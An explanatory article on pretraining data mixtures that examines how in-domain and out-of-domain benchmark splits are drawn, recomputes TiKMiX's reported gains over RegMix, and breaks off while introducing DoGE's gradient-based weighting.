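# Testing whether a pretraining data mixture improves generalisation: in-domain and out-of-domain benchmark suites

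## What a data mixture is and what "out-of-domain" can mean

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The text comes from sources such as crawled web pages, code repositories, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and forums, and the proportions in which developers combine them are the data mixture. Developers tune the mixture because it affects what the finished model can do. Researchers who propose a new mixture often claim that it makes the model generalise better, meaning that it helps on tasks beyond those the tuning aimed at. The usual evidence is results on two suites of test sets, or benchmarks. The in-domain suite is close to the target of the tuning and the out-of-domain suite is further away, so a gain on the second is taken as a sign of generalisation. However,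 researchers draw the line between the suites in at least three different ways, so the same words can support quite different conclusions.

### Domains and weights

A domain is any group of text that developers treat as one unit when they set the mixture's proportions. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a data-mixing framework from the Allen Institute for AI, describes domains as ranging from coarse sources, which record where text came from, to fine topics, which divide one source by subject. A corpus can be divided in more than one way. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divides the same 200 billion tokens of web text once into 24 topics and once into 288 pairs of topic and format, such as science with academic writing.

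A mixture over *n* domains is a list of non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one. With a training budget of R tokens, domain *i* supplies wᵢR of them. In the training procedure described in *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each step picks domains at random according to the weights, draws a sequence of tokens from each, and adjusts the model to lower its loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

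Because the weights sum to one, raising one share lowers at least one other. Suppose a budget of 100 billion tokens is 70% web text, 20% code and 10% mathematics. Doubling mathematics to 20% and shrinking the others in proportion leaves web text at 62.2% and code at 17.8%. The extra 10 billion tokens of mathematics replace about 7.8 billion tokens of web text and 2.2 billion of code. Any change in the model's scores is therefore the combined effect of adding data from one source and removing data from the others.

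Ye and colleagues put the interplay between domains into a formula. For a fixed model size and amount of training, they predict the loss on domain *i* as

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(tᵢ₁w₁ + tᵢ₂w₂ + … + tᵢₙwₙ),

where cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove and tᵢⱼ expresses how text from domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*. A negative tᵢⱼ means that it helps. Transfer, a gain on one kind of task from data chosen for another, would appear here as a helpful coefficient between two different domains. On the Pile, a public corpus that Ye and colleagues grouped into five broad domains, most pairs had little to do with each other, and the loss on a domain depended mainly on the share of its own kind of text. There were exceptions in both directions: dialogue helped with internet text, and symbolic data hurt prose.

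Because the proportions sum to one, adding the same constant to every t in the formula and dividing kᵢ by the exponential of that constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Training runs on different mixtures can therefore show only whether a domain helps more or less than the domains it replaces. Baniecki and colleagues account for this by centring their coefficients on zero, so each one gives a domain's value relative to the average domain.

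### Choosing the weights

The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, writes the choice of a mixture as two nested problems:

Inner: θ(w) = the parameters θ that minimise w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

Outer: w* = the weights w that minimise L_val(θ(w))

θ is the model's parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) is its average loss on domain *i*, and L_val is its loss on validation data held out of training. Developers train a model on each candidate mixture and pick the mixture whose model has the lowest validation loss.

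Nobody solves this exactly at full scale, because testing one candidate mixture in the outer problem means completing the inner one, which is an entire pretraining run. Following the gradient of the outer score also takes a great deal of computation, since it means differentiating through the whole course of training. Researchers therefore use approximations. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, replace the inner training with a single update step of a small proxy model, and repeat this with updated mixture weights as the proxy trains. A more common approach is to train many proxy models on random mixtures, fit a regression that predicts scores from mixture weights, and use it to choose the mixture for the large model. Baniecki and colleagues trained 512 proxies of 30 million parameters each to choose a mixture of 24 topics for a model of one billion parameters. There is little agreement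 on the details, and the number of proxy runs ranges from 4 to 512 among the six earlier methods that Chen and colleagues tabulate in *Olmix*.

The amount of text in each domain also limits the mixture. If a small domain gets a large weight, the model trains on the same documents repeatedly, with diminishing returns after a few passes. Many methods did not account for this, but newer ones cap each domain's weight. In *LinMix*, the corpus holds 200 billion tokens and the target model trains on 32 billion, so a topic that makes up 1% of the corpus can fill at most 6.25% of the mixture before its text repeats.

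The outer problem also sets the aim, so a mixture is "best" only for the validation score used to select it. When Baniecki and colleagues tuned their mixture of 24 topics for HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, four topics reached their upper limits: Health, Home & Hobbies, Food & Dining, and Adult. That mixture may well be sensible for HellaSwag, but it would be a strange general-purpose corpus.

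### Baselines

A claim that a mixture is better needs a baseline, usually one of two simple rules. Uniform weighting gives each of *n* domains the weight 1/n. Proportional weighting, or the "natural distribution", gives each domain its share of the corpus. The resulting weights can differ greatly. Fan and colleagues note that 72.6% of RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus, comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and only 1.7% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Uniform weights over its seven sources would give each 14.3%, a more than eightfold rise for Stack Exchange. Developers can choose a mixture between the two by setting a "temperature" T, raising every share to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. T = 1 gives proportional weights, a very large T approaches uniform weights, and T = 2 reduces the 43-to-1 ratio between Common Crawl and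 Stack Exchange to about 6.5 to 1.

A practical advantage of proportional weighting, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues, is that it keeps the heaviest reuse of any one dataset as low as possible for a fixed budget. Uniform weights depend on how the corpus is divided into domains. Splitting Common Crawl into ten topics, while leaving RedPajama's other six sources whole, raises Common Crawl's share under uniform weighting from 14.3% to 62.5% without changing the text. The size of a gain over uniform weights therefore depends partly on how the corpus was divided.

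### Perplexity, bits-per-byte and accuracy

Perplexity on held-out text is the measure closest to the training objective. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and lower is better. Perplexities are not directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes of text and by ln 2 to get bits-per-byte. For example, if one model has a loss of 2.0 on tokens that average four bytes and another has a loss of 2.5 on tokens that average five, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, but both need 0.72 bits per byte and fit the text equally well.

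The choice of evaluation text also matters. Pooling all the text into one score assumes that a model that fits the pool well also fits its parts well. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured fit to 546 domains of English and code separately, and found that models pretrained only on Common Crawl fitted many of them anomalously badly.

Mixture researchers now often score benchmark answers in bits-per-byte, the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. *Olmix* minimises the average of this score over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. The score is steadier than accuracy, which changes only when a right answer overtakes a wrong one. Small models are near chance on many tasks, but the probability they give the right answer shifts with any improvement. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues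 (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model in a single training run. They recommend probability-based scores for decisions at small scale. But bits-per-byte ignores the wrong answers. If more science text makes all four options of a science question likelier by the same factor, bits-per-byte improves but the model still picks the same answer.

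Most papers' headline tables report multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. A base model, which has had pretraining but no instruction tuning, can be scored in two ways. The letter format prints the options as A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters. The cloze format puts each answer's text after the question and picks the likeliest, usually after correcting for length, since short answers otherwise have an advantage. Small models generally cannot handle the letter format. The choice of format greatly affects the score. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports published ARC Challenge scores for one model, Llama 2 13B, ranging from 48.8% to 67.6%. Gains from a better mixture are often only one or two percentage points, so accuracies should be compared only when the same team measured them in the same way.

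### The benchmarks that recur

Eight benchmarks recur in this literature. The question counts below are for the test or validation sets that Gu and colleagues list, except that the counts for TriviaQA and MathQA cover the whole dataset.

| Benchmark | Content | Answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects across the humanities and sciences | one of four | 14,042 |
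| HellaSwag | the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | one of four | 10,042 |
| ARC | grade-school science, in an Easy and a harder Challenge set | usually one of four | 2,376 and 1,172 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions with evidence documents | short text | 95,000 |
| PIQA | commonsense about physical objects and actions | one of two | 1,838 |
| OpenBookQA | reasoning from a given set of science facts | one of four | 500 |
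| BoolQ | yes/no questions that arose naturally | yes or no | 3,270 |
| MathQA | multi-step mathematical word problems | multiple choice | 37,200 |

Random guessing scores 50% on PIQA and BoolQ and 25% on the four-option sets, so raw scores are not comparable across benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU, against an estimated 89.8% for experts. TriviaQA differs from the others in format. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it by pairing questions by trivia enthusiasts with independently gathered documents, about six per question. Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) took the problems in MathQA from an earlier collection at the level of graduate admission tests and had crowd workers write out the operations that solve each one.

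### Three meanings of "out-of-domain"

Some papers use "out-of-domain" to describe the task. They classify a benchmark as out-of-domain if its subject, format and required skill differ from those of the tasks the researchers regard as central. On this basis, *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and TriviaQA as in-domain, and PIQA, OpenBookQA, BoolQ and MathQA as out-of-domain. Other researchers can classify the same benchmarks differently. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) counts PIQA and OpenBookQA among its targeted tasks, along with ARC and HellaSwag.

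"Out-of-domain" can also mean that the model saw none of that kind of text in pretraining, as when Fan and colleagues leave a domain out of the corpus and measure the loss on it. In principle this is a matter of fact and needs no judgement about similarity. But web crawls contain copies of text from many sources, so removing a Wikipedia dataset does not remove the Wikipedia passages that other sites have reproduced.

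Sometimes "out-of-domain" describes how the developers chose the mixture. A benchmark is held out if its examples and scores played no part in that choice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) separates "evaluation-aware" selection, which aims at the benchmarks that later appear in the results, from "evaluation-blind" selection, which aims at others. A held-out benchmark can still have familiar content. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a development suite of 43 tasks and four further benchmarks that the team set aside to guard against overfitting to that suite. The team picked each of the four to match an ability it was deliberately building. Holding out questions is weaker than holding out a benchmark. Baniecki and colleagues tune on the training questions of ARC and report accuracy on its test questions, which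 is sound practice against leaked answers, but they are still tuning for ARC.

The same benchmark can be out-of-domain in one sense and in-domain in another. Suppose a team trains on web pages, encyclopaedia articles and code, chooses the mixture that does best on four-option questions in school biology, and then reports a score on a yes/no quiz about beekeeping. The quiz is out-of-domain by task, because its format is new and its subject is a craft. It is in-domain by corpus, because the web pages include thousands of posts by beekeepers. It is out-of-domain by selection, provided nobody looked at it before choosing the mixture. If two mixtures had tied on biology and the team had used the beekeeping score to break the tie, the quiz would have become a selection target and so in-domain by selection, even with the quiz and corpus unchanged. If the team had instead filtered every page about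 bees out of the web text, the quiz would be out-of-domain by corpus as well as by task and selection.

The meaning of "better generalisation" depends on what "out-of-domain" refers to. When it refers to tasks, the claim is that a mixture helps with subjects or skills unlike those it was meant for. Higher scores on both suites are weak support for this claim, because a model that has learned more from its training tends to improve on nearly every benchmark. Stronger support would be effective robustness, an out-of-domain score higher than the in-domain score predicts. Researchers also have to sort the benchmarks into the two suites before seeing the results, or they can move a benchmark to whichever suite makes the mixture look better.

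When "out-of-domain" means absent from the training corpus, the claim is that one weighting of the available domains transfers better to an absent domain, giving a lower loss on it than another weighting does with the same model and number of tokens. This can be true even if text from the absent domain was used to choose the weights. Fan and colleagues choose weights this way, so their target domain is outside the training corpus but still influences the mixture.

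When "out-of-domain" refers to selection, the claim is that the gain does not come from luck or from fitting the mixture to one benchmark's quirks. Luck can account for much of a measured gain. Suppose 20 mixtures are equally good and each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring mixture will, on average, score about 1.9 points above its true level. On a held-out benchmark with independent noise, that same mixture will, on average, score at its true level. But a held-out gain of this sort doesn't show how far the improvement extends to other subjects, since a second set of school biology questions would serve just as well as the beekeeping quiz.

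Chen and colleagues note in their survey that the field has no standard protocol. Some studies use validation loss as a guide and others use task accuracy. Some test on the distribution they trained on, some on a subset of the training domains, and some outside them. Studies also measure budgets differently, in tokens, training steps, arithmetic operations or hours. The survey cautions that out-of-distribution results need careful interpretation because each study constructs its domains differently. Its own definition of out-of-distribution is broad, covering both evaluation domains that do not overlap with the training domains and domains that differ only in source, task format, language or style. Two papers can therefore both report an out-of-distribution gain even though one kept a whole language out of its corpus and the other only changed the form of the questions.

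## Benchmarks sorted by subject and format

Sorting benchmarks by subject and format is the easiest way to test whether a mixture generalises. It only requires deciding which benchmarks go in which group, with no change to the training corpus. TiKMiX, a method that Wang and colleagues at ByteDance published in August 2025, is a useful case because their tables are complete enough to recalculate. They compare eight mixtures on nine benchmarks, five in-domain and four out-of-domain. With their best mixture, a one-billion-parameter model averages 2.0 points higher across the nine benchmarks than with RegMix, an earlier method that relies on proxy models and a regression. They conclude from the gains in both groups that the method helps to "foster robust generalization".

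### How TiKMiX sets the weights

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that the most useful mixture changes as training goes on, so they re-estimate it partway through. Their estimate uses an influence function, which approximates how a score f would change if training gave slightly more weight to a chosen group of texts S:

I(S) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ), summed over the texts z in S

Here ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on text z of a model with parameters θ, ∇ is a gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The sum on the right gives the direction in which training on the group moves the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns this direction into an estimated shift in the parameters, and multiplying by the gradient of f turns the shift into a change in the score. The gradients for a whole domain can be added up first, so the compute-heavy multiplication by H⁻¹ happens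 only once per domain. The result is a rough guide because the derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, and a language model halfway through pretraining is not.

The influence of every domain on every validation task goes into a matrix with one row per task. A mixture's predicted effect on a task is the weighted sum along its row, which Wang and colleagues divide by the row's largest entry so that tasks are comparable. They then choose the weights that minimise

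(standard deviation of the effects) − (sum of the effects) − (entropy of the weights)

The first term penalises uneven gains, the second rewards a large total gain, and the third rewards spreading the weights over many domains. This version, TiKMiX-D, also requires the predicted effect on each task to be at least as good as under the previous mixture. A second version, TiKMiX-M, accounts for interactions between domains. It measures the influence of many mixtures near the TiKMiX-D solution, fits a regression to the results and searches for the mixture with the best predicted value.

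Wang and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. Across 254 mixtures, the weighted sum of the domains' separate influences correlated with the influence of the mixed data at 0.85 on ARC, 0.85 on HellaSwag and 0.93 on TriviaQA. This supports adding influences together, but it compares influence estimates only with each other, not with benchmark scores. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model on each of ten mixtures, using 500 billion tokens per model, and found that total influence correlated with average benchmark performance at 0.79. With only ten mixtures, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

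All the training text comes from RefinedWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages, which a classifier sorts into 26 topics. The eight mixtures therefore differ only in how much of each kind of web page they contain. The one-billion-parameter (1B) models train on one trillion tokens, in two stages of 500 billion, with a new mixture for the second. The seven-billion-parameter (7B) models train on 500 billion tokens and then 200 billion. For at least one rival method, Wang and colleagues rescaled the best mixture from its original paper to fit the domains they had, which may put that method at a disadvantage. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), which also uses published weights for its baselines, warns that those methods might have produced different weights if run on its data.

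### The reasons for the split

Wang and colleagues describe their five in-domain benchmarks (counting ARC Easy and ARC Challenge separately) as "thematically aligned with our method's primary optimization goals". They justify each of the four out-of-domain benchmarks individually: PIQA tests intuition about physical objects rather than academic knowledge, OpenBookQA tests the combination of science facts, BoolQ tests the reading of natural questions, and MathQA tests symbolic reasoning.

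The paper does not list the validation tasks that make up the rows of the influence matrix. But its charts of each domain's influence, drawn for both model sizes, cover ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TriviaQA, which are exactly the in-domain benchmarks. The additivity check also uses three of these four. The in-domain benchmarks are therefore probably the ones the method measured and optimised for, though this is an inference. If so, the out-of-domain benchmarks were not used to choose the mixture, which would make them better evidence than their description by subject and format suggests. Any that did have a row in the matrix would be targeted benchmarks too, despite being labelled out-of-domain.

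### Where the gains come from

The paper gives an average over all nine benchmarks but not for either of the two groups. The figures below, in percentage points of accuracy, are recomputed from its main table for the 1B model. "Human" and "Average" are Wang and colleagues' column names for two of the baselines.

| Mixture | In-domain (5) | Out-of-domain (4) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.50 | 47.08 | 43.42 |
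| DoReMi | 40.26 | 47.98 | 43.69 |
| Average | 40.06 | 47.03 | 43.16 |
| QUAD | 40.42 | 48.35 | 43.94 |
| Pile-CC | 39.80 | 46.88 | 42.94 |
| RegMix | 40.54 | 48.13 | 43.91 |
| TiKMiX-D | 42.72 | 49.08 | 45.54 |
| TiKMiX-M | 42.94 | 49.58 | 45.89 |

TiKMiX-M beats RegMix by 2.40 points in-domain and 1.45 out-of-domain. The scores of the six baselines span 0.74 points in-domain and 1.48 out-of-domain, so the in-domain gain is more than three times the spread among baselines, while the out-of-domain gain is about equal to it. QUAD, which clusters the data and selects among the clusters during training, is a slightly stronger baseline than RegMix overall. Its advantage over RegMix is larger out-of-domain, where TiKMiX-M leads QUAD by 1.2 points.

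Most of each group's gain comes from one source. The next table compares RegMix with TiKMiX-M on each benchmark. The "no-skill" column gives the score from random guessing or, for BoolQ, from always giving the more common answer.

| Benchmark | Group | No-skill score | Range over eight mixtures | RegMix | TiKMiX-M | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | in | 25 | 30.9–32.2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 |
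| HellaSwag | in | 25 | 55.3–57.4 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 0.6 |
| ARC Easy | in | 25 | 62.8–70.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 4.5 |
| ARC Challenge | in | 25 | 32.1–38.3 | 33.2 | 38.3 | 5.1 |
| TriviaQA | in | about 0 | 15.5–17.7 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| PIQA | out | 50 | 69.2–74.5 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 1.2 |
| OpenBookQA | out | 25 | 34.6–37.4 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| BoolQ | out | 62 | 56.3–62.2 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 3.3 |
| MathQA | out | 20 | 22.5–24.2 | 23.3 | 24.2 | 0.9 |

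The five in-domain gains add up to 12.0 points, of which the two ARC tests account for 9.6. The four out-of-domain gains add up to 5.8 points, of which BoolQ accounts for 3.3. Without ARC and BoolQ, both groups gain an average of about 0.8 points. The better in-domain result therefore depends entirely on ARC, although it looks like a natural result of tuning for those tasks. Counting ARC Easy and Challenge as one benchmark would lower the average in-domain gain from 2.4 points to 1.8.

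A large gain on ARC is still real, amounting to about 107 more correct answers out of 2,376 on the Easy set and 60 out of 1,172 on the Challenge set. But ARC tests school science, and the average makes the gain appear to extend to everyday scenes, trivia and 57 exam subjects, where the model improved much less.

### Scores near guessing level

Two of the four out-of-domain benchmarks were very hard for these models. MathQA has five answer options, and Amini and colleagues give 20.0% as the score for random guessing. All eight mixtures score between 22.5% and 24.2%. A model that solved 4% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 23.2%, and one that solved 5% would score 24.0%, so the entire gain on MathQA amounts to solving about one more problem in every hundred. When nearly all the answers are guesses, the scores give very little evidence about which mixture is better for learning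 mathematics.

BoolQ is a more awkward case because none of the eight mixtures clearly beats always answering "yes". *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected yes/no questions from people's Google searches and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. "Yes" is correct for 62.31% of its training questions, and the paper reports a score of 62% for always giving the more common answer. The best mixture, TiKMiX-M, scores 62.2%, and RegMix scores 58.9%.

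A model could make that improvement without understanding the passages any better. If it answers "yes" to a random share q of the questions, its expected accuracy is 62.3q + 37.7(1 − q), which equals 58.9 when q is 86% and 62.2 when q is almost 100%. So the 3.3 points could come from answering "yes" more often, or from better comprehension in a model that answers "no" too often. The share of "yes" answers, or separate accuracies for the two kinds of question, would distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

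Other researchers have had the same problem with BoolQ. *Programming Every Example* (2024), a study of cleaning up pretraining text, excluded it because its scores fluctuated severely and tended to fall early in training. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), such tests barely distinguish 1B models trained on text chosen in six different ways. All six models score exactly 57.2% on MultiRC, a reading test, as they would if they all gave the same answer to every question. On MMLU they score between 25.8% and 26.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

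One response is to choose benchmarks that small models can do. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) tracks accuracy during training and keeps only ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA and SciQ, another set of science questions, because scores on the rest change too little. The formal criteria in *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, are that scores on a task should rise steadily with training, differences should be large relative to noise, and the best model should clearly beat a random baseline. BoolQ and MathQA would have trouble meeting the last criterion with the 1B TiKMiX models. But screening favours benchmarks that respond quickly to the choice of data, so applying it to the out-of-domain group may leave mostly tasks that resemble the in-domain ones. In Wang and colleagues' case, it would leave PIQA and OpenBookQA, with an average gain of 0.8 points.

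### The larger model

A gain is easier to detect in the 7B models because their scores are further from the floor. At this size, Wang and colleagues compare only TiKMiX-D with RegMix, and they omit BoolQ without explanation.

| Benchmark | Group | RegMix, 7B | TiKMiX-D, 7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | in | 40.7 | 41.5 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | in | 76.6 | 76.4 | −0.2 |
| ARC Easy | in | 78.5 | 78.4 | −0.1 |
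| ARC Challenge | in | 49.4 | 50.2 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA | in | 46.4 | 45.3 | −1.1 |
| PIQA | out | 79.1 | 79.2 | 0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | out | 43.2 | 45.4 | 2.2 |
| MathQA | out | 28.8 | 29.9 | 1.1 |

The average gain is 0.04 points in-domain and 1.13 out-of-domain. Wang and colleagues write that the method "significantly outperforms" RegMix on both groups, but in-domain it is ahead on two benchmarks and behind on three, and the total is a tie. They report no significance test. OpenBookQA accounts for 2.2 of the 3.4 points gained across the three out-of-domain benchmarks. Its test set has 500 questions, so this is 11 more correct answers. The gain on the other two averages 0.6 points.

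At 1B, TiKMiX-D gained 2.18 points in-domain and 0.47 on the same three out-of-domain benchmarks. The pattern reverses at 7B, where scores stay flat on the tasks the method apparently optimised for and improve on the others. It is hard to see why tuning for ARC and TriviaQA would help with mathematics problems but not with ARC and TriviaQA. Perhaps the mixture helps broadly and the in-domain scores were low by chance, or the out-of-domain gains are mostly luck on a small test. One comparison at one size can't distinguish these explanations.

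Over the eight benchmarks common to both model sizes, TiKMiX-D's lead over RegMix shrinks from about 1.5 points at 1B to 0.45 at 7B. TiKMiX-M, the better method at 1B, has no 7B result. Wang and colleagues suggest that the advantage could grow with more training data, since the 7B model's scores were still improving steadily.

Some of the numbers also differ between tables. RegMix scores 33.2 on ARC Challenge and 23.3 on MathQA in the main 1B table, but 32.2 and 23.2 in the table comparing model sizes. The printed nine-benchmark average of 43.9 fits the main table's figures. The printed average for TiKMiX-D at 7B is 56.0, but its eight rows average 55.8, and using the row average reduces the overall gain from 0.7 to 0.45. The 1B averages in the same table are left over from the nine-benchmark comparison, although the table has only eight rows. The mixture changes every 200 billion tokens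 according to one passage, but only once, after 500 billion, according to the set-up. No single discrepancy affects the conclusions much, but several of the gains under discussion are no bigger than the discrepancies.

A more serious problem is the lack of repeated runs with different random seeds, without which a reader cannot tell how much two models trained on the same mixture would differ. The nearest substitute is a pair of runs in which Wang and colleagues estimated influence from 0.1 billion and 0.5 billion tokens. The two models differ by at most 0.2 points on any benchmark, which is reassuring. However, two mixtures chosen from training loss instead of influence, using 5 billion and 10 billion tokens, produced models 1.7 points apart on ARC Easy and 1.0 apart on ARC Challenge. It is unclear whether the difference in data or chance caused these gaps. The first of these two models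 also averages 44.3 over the nine benchmarks, which is better than any baseline in the main table and reduces TiKMiX-D's overall lead from 1.6 points to 1.2.

### What gains in both groups rule out

Having two groups of benchmarks is still useful because a mixture tuned for school science leaves less room for other text and could easily have made the model worse at everything else. A table with only the tuned benchmarks would not show this. At 1B, TiKMiX-M is ahead of RegMix on all nine benchmarks tested, which is decent evidence that the ARC gains did not come with losses on everyday reasoning or trivia.

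The results also count against the explanation that the mixture merely suits four-option questions. PIQA has two options and TriviaQA requires a written answer, and both improved by more than a point. PIQA is the most important evidence because it is the only out-of-domain benchmark on which the 1B models are well above the no-skill score. Its gain is about 22 questions out of 1,838. But PIQA, like HellaSwag, is about everyday situations, so it may be similar to a task the mixture targeted.

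The gains could still reflect general improvement. If RefinedWeb contains some topics that teach a model very little, any mixture with less of them would raise most scores, whatever it was tuned for. Measuring effective robustness would help separate general improvement from transfer, but it requires many more than eight models. The benchmarks also don't test code or languages other than English, where the mixture could make performance worse.

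### Whether the split separates different tasks

The strength of the test depends on how far apart the groups are, and OpenBookQA and ARC are very close. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions written for human exams. Its Challenge set contains only questions that a retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program both got wrong. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA later that year and shares three authors with the ARC paper. OpenBookQA also consists of elementary science questions, nearly always in the same four-option form. Crowd workers wrote each question from a science fact and had to revise it if a retrieval program or a word-association program could answer it.

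OpenBookQA's questions are based on facts that also have a connection with ARC. Mihaylov and colleagues took their "book" of 1,326 facts from *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018), a collection written to explain the answers to 1,680 elementary science exam questions. According to *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021), those exam questions come from the ARC corpus.

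Wang and colleagues justify classing OpenBookQA as out-of-domain by its need to combine several facts, but they describe ARC Challenge as needing multi-step reasoning too. The two benchmarks are also usually run the same way, since the evaluation standard of Gu and colleagues gives them the same question-and-answer prompt and the same correction to the answer probabilities. OpenBookQA does differ in that crowd workers wrote its questions, which lean on common knowledge, such as that a steel spoon is made of metal. Still, it should be the benchmark most likely to benefit from training that helps with ARC.

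TiKMiX-M gained 5.1 points on ARC Challenge but only 0.4 on OpenBookQA, which is two questions. The small test set may partly explain this: if two models get different results on a fifth of the 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about two points. OpenBookQA scores may also respond weakly to changes in data. In the 1B results in *Predictive Data Selection*, the six selection methods range from 39.2% to 48.3% on ARC Easy but only from 29.0% to 31.2% on OpenBookQA, although methods that do better on one tend to do better on the other. At 7B, however, TiKMiX gained 2.2 points on OpenBookQA and almost none on ARC Easy. Sorting by subject and format did not predict which scores would move together.

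Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* puts PIQA in its core group, together with ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TriviaQA. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which concerns further training of finished models, counts MMLU and HellaSwag as in-domain but ARC Challenge as out-of-domain. Applying such changes to the TiKMiX-M gains over RegMix gives quite different pictures:

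| Grouping | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.40 | 1.45 |
| PIQA moved in-domain | 2.20 | 1.53 |
| OpenBookQA moved in-domain | 2.07 | 1.80 |
| ARC Challenge moved out-of-domain | 1.73 | 2.18 |
| Both ARC sets moved out-of-domain | 0.80 | 2.57 |

With ARC Challenge on the other side of the line, the same model appears to generalise better than it does its own job.

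### How other mixture papers group their tests

Several mixture and data-selection papers from 2025 and 2026 do not label benchmarks as in-domain or out-of-domain. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) groups twelve benchmarks by skill into two reading, four reasoning and six knowledge tasks. The counts would fit a grouping that puts HellaSwag and PIQA under reasoning, and ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA under knowledge. Each of these pairs would combine benchmarks from different TiKMiX groups. *TANDEM* (2026) reports six clusters of tasks and finds its mixture better than or level with the alternatives in five. Such clusters don't indicate whether a mixture generalises, but they do show where it falls short, which a single out-of-domain average can hide. *FastMix* (2026) does not group its benchmarks. It bases its claim of robust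 generalisation on a top average rank over 14 tasks, with the best score on nine, so "generalisation" there means doing well on many benchmarks.

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* measures loss on held-out text from the training sources separately from loss on downstream tasks. It chooses one mixture for each loss and one for both together, then trains 1B models on 100 billion tokens to compare the mixtures. This approach is more principled because the distance between the two kinds of evaluation doesn't depend on a judgement about subject matter.

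*On-Policy Self-Training* varies the target benchmarks the most. It retrains a small model, Gemma 4 E2B, on topics from two of three in-domain benchmarks at a time (MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems). The out-of-domain average rises by 0.2 points with topics from MMLU and HellaSwag, by 1.9 with HellaSwag and GSM8K, and by 3.9 with MMLU and GSM8K. MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, again accounts for most of the variation. Its score falls by 8.5 points in the first case, falls by 0.7 in the second and rises by 7.6 in the third, while the ARC Challenge score rises by between 3.9 and 5.8 every time. It is hard to regard MATH-500 as far from a training set that includes GSM8K topics.

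But leaving out each benchmark's topics in turn also gives a direct measurement that the TiKMiX tables lack. MMLU gains 10.2 points when the model trains only on MMLU topics and 5.1 when it trains only on HellaSwag and GSM8K topics, so half of the improvement did not depend on targeting MMLU.

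## Leaving a whole source out of the training corpus

Removing a source from the corpus requires less judgement from the researcher than sorting benchmarks by subject does. Fan and colleagues brought this design into research on data mixtures in 2023 with DoGE (Domain Reweighting with Generalization Estimation). They distinguish "universal generalization", a low average loss over all the sources in the corpus, from "out-of-domain generalization", a low loss on a source that the corpus lacks. Their practical concern is subjects and languages that have too little text to affect pretraining much, for which developers need to know which plentiful sources are the best substitutes.

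### How DoGE sets the weights

The method starts from a single training step of a small proxy model. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on source *j*, let g_T be the gradient of the loss on the absent target T, and let wⱼ be the weight of source *j*. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − η(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ)

For a small step, the change in the target's loss is roughly the inner product of the target's gradient and the movement of the parameters:

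ℓ_T(θ′) ≈ ℓ_T(θ) + g_T · (θ′ − θ) = ℓ_T(θ) − η(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ), where sⱼ = gⱼ · g_T

The score sⱼ is positive if a step on source *j* also lowers the target's loss and negative if it raises it. A source should therefore get weight when its gradient points the same way as the target's. The score is the influence function from TiKMiX with the opposite sign and without the multiplication by H⁻¹, which takes a lot of compute.

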